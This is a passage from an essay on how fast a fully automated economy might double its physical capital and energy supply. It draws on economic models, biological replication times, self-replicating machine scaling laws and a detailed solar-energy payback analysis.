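| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

He considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. The next takes about half as long, because by then the economy has built the industries it needs. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, since the makers of machinery and buildings cannot expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, because most of that capital either makes things people need or is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

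The pattern resembles that of the war, when aircraft output doubled every nine months and total manufacturing took about four years to double. This pattern also makes Forethought's estimate of a year or less look much too short for a first doubling from today's economy.

Four to five years could be optimistic. The model assumes full automation everywhere from the start, a planner who makes no mistakes, and every industry running day and night at once. With present operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without construction delays or any growth in consumption. But companies may expand their machinery and power industries before full automation arrives, which would shorten the wait.

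### The case for slower growth

The philosopher Magnus Vinding expects robot numbers to grow much more slowly. He has pointed out that the number of working robots rises by about 12% a year, doubling roughly every six years. In a forum discussion, he called this figure an example and based his argument on a longer trend. Machines have taken over more and more of the work that drives growth, from lifting to calculation, yet economic growth has fallen by almost half since the 1960s. He expects machines to keep taking over tasks gradually, without a sudden surge in growth.

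Another participant replied that the growth of today's robots is a poor guide to demand for much more capable ones, just as early sales of personal computers were a poor guide in 1975 to their future. I find this reply convincing if robots become able to do most manual jobs within a few years, but Vinding's forecast is much more plausible if they master one job at a time over several decades.

Chip making could also slow growth, even under full automation. A reader of Binder's series argued that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to build, so extra spending might not speed it up enough. He thought a chip shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be easier to produce in quantity, because they do not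 require the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon.

Binder argues that a mature economy could build more chip plants, but this does not cover the first years of a boom. Writing as djbinder, he added that his results for the transition also made him sceptical of a chip shortage. But a model with only 71 industries cannot settle the matter, because the capital stock of the whole electronics group is a poor guide to how quickly a few specialised suppliers could expand. Chips could therefore delay the first doublings, and Binder's estimate of four to five years does not specifically allow for that delay.

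### If people still have to do some of the work

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, question whether full automation will come soon. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

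(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and zero means not at all. Jones and Tonetti use a value of one half, which makes the exponent 1. In an earlier version of the paper, they applied the formula to all mental work, which they put at a third of the economy. Perfect automation of that work would raise output by only 50%.

The same formula gives a twentyfold rise if machines take over 95% of tasks. It assumes that the people doing the remaining 5% get no help, but workers who lost their old jobs could join them. If one worker in twenty does those tasks now and everyone else can learn them, output could rise twentyfold even when σ is zero. Twentyfold growth is just over four doublings, so an industrial explosion could start even if a few tasks still required people. Those tasks would eventually stop it, because growth would then depend on the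 number of workers and how quickly they improved.

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti project economic growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating, and income in their equations becomes infinite around 2060. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that the numbers may change. Even their fast case takes decades because growth explodes only once machines can do the last tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

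Jones's critics think automation will arrive sooner than he assumes. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30%. An economy doubles in 5.7 years at 13% and in 2.6 years at 30%. Other economists expect far less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points.

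These are forecasts of productivity or GDP, which values goods and services at market prices. Physical output can grow faster than GDP when machines make goods cheaper. American aircraft output rose 45-fold by weight during the war but only 30-fold in value. In an automated economy, people might spend most of their income on care, teaching and other work they still want humans to do. Steel and electricity output could then double every couple of years while GDP grew much more slowly.

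## The fastest possible doubling: living things and energy

Estimates based on today's factories cannot show how fast robots and factories could double with better technology. Living things are one source of evidence, because they copy themselves and some do so very quickly. Energy is another, because any growing economy has to build its own power supply.

### Organisms that double in hours or days

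An organism takes energy and materials from its surroundings and makes more of every part of itself, which is roughly what an automated economy would have to do. The table gives doubling times in good conditions. Most of the figures come from Shulman's interviews and Forethought's note.

| Organism | Doubling time | Source of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast bacteria | 20 to 60 minutes | Ready-made food |
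| Fast cyanobacteria (microbes that photosynthesise) | 2 to 24 hours | Sunlight |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | 1 to 5 days | Sunlight |
| Fruit flies | 1 to 3 days | Ready-made food |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Ready-made food |

Shulman told Patel that these organisms show what is physically possible. He found fruit flies interesting because they have brains, so some computing hardware can also double in days. Within a year, an industry that copied itself at that rate would reach the limit on how much heat Earth can shed. But his forecast that doubling would take months does not depend on biology. He also doubted that people could use grown brains as computers, because the brains' connections form partly at random and nobody can copy a trained AI into them.

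In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar rely more heavily on biology. They want a replicator that could eventually rebuild a whole modern economy, so they exclude bacteria as too simple and look for the fastest-reproducing animals with brains. A fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in about a day. But flies are weak, and nobody knows how to write instructions that a fly's brain would follow. Davidson and Hadshar use rats as a more cautious example, and conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable "upper bound" on how fast robots could double.

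Living examples don't set an upper bound on doubling speed. A fly population that doubles in a day proves that doubling that fast is possible, but some other design might be faster, and a machine that has to make steel might be far slower.

Flies and rats are also weak evidence because their food supplies ready-made molecules, such as amino acids, as well as energy. A robot would have the same advantage if it found finished motors and bearings lying on the ground. One reader of the Forethought note estimated that building an organism from such food takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, while building industrial machinery takes about 100, because industry starts from rock. If flies multiply a hundredfold, their food has to multiply too, so the flies and their food together can double only as fast as the food does.

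Cyanobacteria and duckweed are better evidence because they capture their own energy and make their own molecules. Growth is still easier for them than for a factory, since they take carbon from the air and use minerals already dissolved in water. Duckweed also builds no trunk or branches, and nearly all its cells capture light or absorb nutrients. Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. But these organisms do show that sunlight can support doubling in a day or less, at least for something small and simple.

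### Larger organisms take longer

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin objected that bigger and more complicated organisms take longer to double. He thought mice might need a couple of months. Human populations grow by only about 4% a year even when people have many children, so they take about 17 years to double. An economy that makes computer chips is more complicated than any animal, so he wondered whether it would need years to double.

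Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, put numbers on this pattern. They plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some only proposed, and fitted the line

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M is in kilograms. A replicator 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long. The table compares the line with Shulman's figure for bacteria and with three proposed machines.

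| Replicator | Mass | Time on the fitted line | Observed or proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 10^−15 kg | 53 minutes | 20 to 60 minutes |
| Any 1 kg machine | 1 kg | 7 months | |
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxon" | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

NASA's lunar factory, designed in 1980, was meant to build a copy of itself on the Moon in one year. Freitas and Merkle describe it as close to the biological trend line, which is fair on a chart that covers almost 20 orders of magnitude in mass, but its replication time is a tenth of what the line predicts. The factory is weak evidence that large machines can replicate faster than the biological trend predicts, because nobody has built it and the one-year figure is only an estimate. The reader who compared the energy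 requirements also says the design barely covers making electronics.

The line shows the time between generations, and animals with large litters double their numbers in less time than that. For a 300-gram rat, the line gives a generation time of five months, but the doubling time is six weeks.

It is also hard to know what mass to use for an economy. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, and for that mass the line gives a replication time of more than 3,000 years, but world output doubles in about 14 years. A tonne of bacteria doubles as fast as a gram if every cell has enough food, because each cell copies itself. For an economy, the relevant mass is similarly that of the smallest group of factories that can copy itself, including its mines and chip plants, and nobody knows how small such a group could be.

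Machines may not follow the biological line. One explanation for the quarter power is that living tissue distributes energy and materials through branching networks, such as blood vessels. Engines and electric motors follow a one-third power instead. On that scaling, a 100-tonne machine would take 46 times as long to replicate as a 1 kg machine, compared with 18 times on the biological line. Freitas and Merkle say the question needs more research, and that replication time also depends on the number of parts and on how much of the work the machine does itself. A Lego robot built by Suthakorn and Chirikjian copies itself far faster than its mass would suggest, but it is a comparatively simple device.

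Shulman accepted that the trend is real but attributed much of it to food. A wild chicken spends its time searching for food and gains little energy from it. Farm breeds with unlimited feed grow far larger in six weeks than a wild adult. People are slow because each child also has to spend years learning. An AI system needs to learn only once, because its owner can copy what it learned into each new machine.

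The point about copying is convincing. Copying removes the years of training that make human workers slow to replace, though it doesn't make robot bodies any faster to build. The chicken comparison is less persuasive. A six-week-old farm chicken is large but too young to lay eggs, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast a flock can double. Its growth also depends on farmers who grow the grain and heat the barns. An automated economy would have to supply its own equivalent of feed and heat, so how fast it grew would depend on how quickly it could expand its supply of energy and materials.

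### Would smaller machines double faster?

If size slows replication, engineers could try making the machinery smaller. Freitas and Merkle point out that a small robot arm can move its tip about as fast as a large one, but over a shorter distance. An arm one-tenth as long finishes each movement in a tenth of the time, so a machine built from such arms could copy itself about ten times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar add that small objects have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in materials more quickly. They expect this advantage to push industry towards ever smaller machines, ending in nanotechnology, which would build things with machinery on the scale of atoms.

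Freitas and Merkle consider replicators that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds. Twenty doublings would multiply their number a millionfold in under six hours (the book gives 2.5 days, apparently because of a misplaced zero). But their theoretical design for such a machine is at least a thousand times slower than an organism of the same mass.

Small machines also lose some of their advantage in large numbers. When they pile up, those in the middle cannot easily get rid of heat, and the pile cools no faster than one large machine. Each tiny replicator must also carry its own factory, while an excavator can be built in a separate plant. Some products also have to be large. One forum participant suggested breeding fly-sized organisms and then merging them into big working robots through something like metamorphosis. One of the Forethought note's authors replied that metamorphosis changes a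 single organism, and that combining millions of them would be a big jump.

Shulman thought machines could probably improve on biology in some important ways. He did not rely on nanotechnology because its chemistry is controversial and he could reach similar conclusions without it.

### From one year to less than a second

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate the maximum speed from experience curves, which describe how a product's cost falls each time its cumulative production doubles. They ask whether robots could reach biological doubling times before Earth runs out of energy for them.

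One estimate starts from a doubling time of one year and fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts to Earth. If robots used 5% of it and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, Earth could support 10^14 of them, a billion times as many as people have built.

They then assume that halving the cost of a robot halves its doubling time. They guess that each halving takes one to five doublings of production, so a tenfold cut in the doubling time would take one to five orders of magnitude of growth. The third column of the table gives their results. The last column repeats the calculation for a 550-fold increase, the most world energy use could grow from today's 18 terawatts before reaching the same 5% of sunlight.

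| Assumption | Growth needed to cut doubling time tenfold | Doubling time after billionfold growth | Doubling time after 550-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100,000-fold | A few days | 3.4 months |
| Median | 1,000-fold | A few hours | 6 weeks |
| Aggressive | Tenfold | Less than a second | 16 hours |

This fails as a forecast. The three assumptions all lie within the paper's likely range, but they give answers that differ by a factor of more than ten million, and the fastest is physically absurd. Experience curves describe costs over the range of production that companies have reached. They don't measure how long it takes to smelt metal or assemble a joint, and those steps would still take time even if a robot cost a billionth as much.

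The energy budget in the calculation is too small even for a doubling time of a few hours. Making steel takes about 13 megajoules per kilogram, so a 50-kilogram robot made entirely of steel would need 650 megajoules. A 100-watt supply would take 75 days to deliver that much, even if the existing robot stood idle.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they left out factories, infrastructure and other machinery. If any essential part of that improves more slowly, it could hold back everything else. The last column, for the power industry, suggests how much this matters. Robots can multiply a billionfold only because there are so few of them now, whereas the power industry is already large and has much less room to grow and learn. The results in that column range from hours to months, so they are little use as a forecast either, but they don't support doublings in under a second.

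### Why energy limits growth

Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. If all the electricity goes into making more panels and nothing else limits production, the number of panels doubles in 0.69 times the payback time, or about seven days. An economy that runs on these panels cannot keep growing faster than that, because its power supply would fall behind.

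Shulman used energy payback times to estimate how fast energy production could double. He told 80,000 Hours that the best solar cells already generate the energy used to make them in under a year, and that thin-film cells in equatorial deserts take about two-thirds of a year. These payback times are calculated by spreading the energy used to build a panel factory over many years of production, so rapid growth would lengthen them. But the cost of solar panels fell from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1 in 2024, and he thought another tenfold improvement was plausible. He concluded that energy production could eventually double in a month.

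The fall in price only weakly supports this, since a panel can become cheaper without taking less energy to make. Binder's fourth paper gives a better test by adding up the energy in each part of a possible system. He puts the energy payback time of today's large solar plants at about a year when he counts the energy in their materials, and at 1.6 years when he uses the American input-output tables.

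More efficient smelting would do little to shorten this time, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. Using less material would save more. Most of the mass in a modern panel is there to help it survive decades outdoors, and that durability is wasteful in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

### A solar panel that lasts one year

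Binder, with help from Claude, designed a system in which every part needs to last only a year. Its solar panel is a thin plastic film that a machine unrolls across the ground and fastens with steel staples. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre and takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make. In a sunny place it would produce an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night, so it would generate as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

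Delivering steady power to a distant factory takes much more equipment. The table covers a system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line.

| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered (megajoules) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The payback time would be 1.7 days without batteries or a long line, and 28 days with batteries and a 3,000-kilometre line. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the 1,000-kilometre system would still need 3.4 days.

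These figures leave out the energy needed to build the factories. Binder's example is a cell for smelting aluminium. Building the cell takes 2.6 terajoules, and making a year's worth of aluminium in it takes about 62, so the cell has to run for 16 days before it has used as much energy as it took to build. The construction energy would hardly matter if it were spread over ten years of production. But in an economy growing at a rate g per day, the average machine is only 1/g days old, so when growth is fast, the energy used to build each machine is spread over much less output.

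For each of the 36 processes in the supply chain, Binder multiplies its share of the payback time by the number of days its equipment needs to break even. These products add up to 154 for the 1,000-kilometre system. The full payback time is then 10.4 + 154g days. Since g can be at most one divided by the payback time,

154g² + 10.4g = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, which means doubling in 13 days. When Binder includes the time needed to process materials and build the plants, the doubling time rises to about 16 days. Most of the plants would take two or three weeks to build, and the aluminium cell about five. He also tests delays of up to 12 days for every link in the supply chain. Across four versions of the system, doubling times stay between about ten days and a month.

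Several parts of the design are unproven:

- The panels use two stacked layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Such cells have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale.
- On each face of the panel, a moisture barrier about a thousandth of a millimetre thick has to protect the cells outdoors for a year. Binder assumes a faster way of making it than the one that makers of flexible electronics use now.
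- The iron-air batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year. Researchers have demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours, though a simpler catalyst would cost just a few points of efficiency.
- Claude sized the factories and estimated how long they would take to build. Nobody has built an aluminium smelter in five weeks.

The batteries also seem to hold only about twelve hours of average output, judging by the energy that goes into them. That is enough for a night but not for a week of cloud, so factories would need more storage or would have to slow down in bad weather.

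None of these problems would obviously turn weeks into years. When Binder assumed the amounts of capital that today's factories need, the system still doubled in 32 days, not counting delays. A few weeks therefore looks fairly solid as a limit on how fast the energy supply could double, provided that engineers can make the panels last. Nanotechnology would need the same batteries and power lines, but Binder thinks it might double in several days if it could use energy where it collected it.

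### Why cheap energy is not enough

Even if the power supply could double in 16 days, the rest of the economy would take longer. When Binder made all energy free in his model of an economy without offices, the doubling time fell only from about seven months to five and a half, because factories still had to make steel, machine tools and everything else with present methods.

Better designs could presumably shorten those times too, but nobody has worked out such designs in the same detail. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing. His solar design avoids most of this difficulty by using only about four grams of silicon switches per square metre of panel. Even so, the plant that makes those simple switches would take 151 days to break even on energy, nearly ten times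 as long as the aluminium cell. An automated economy would need far more silicon than the solar design does, much of it in chips that are considerably harder to make.
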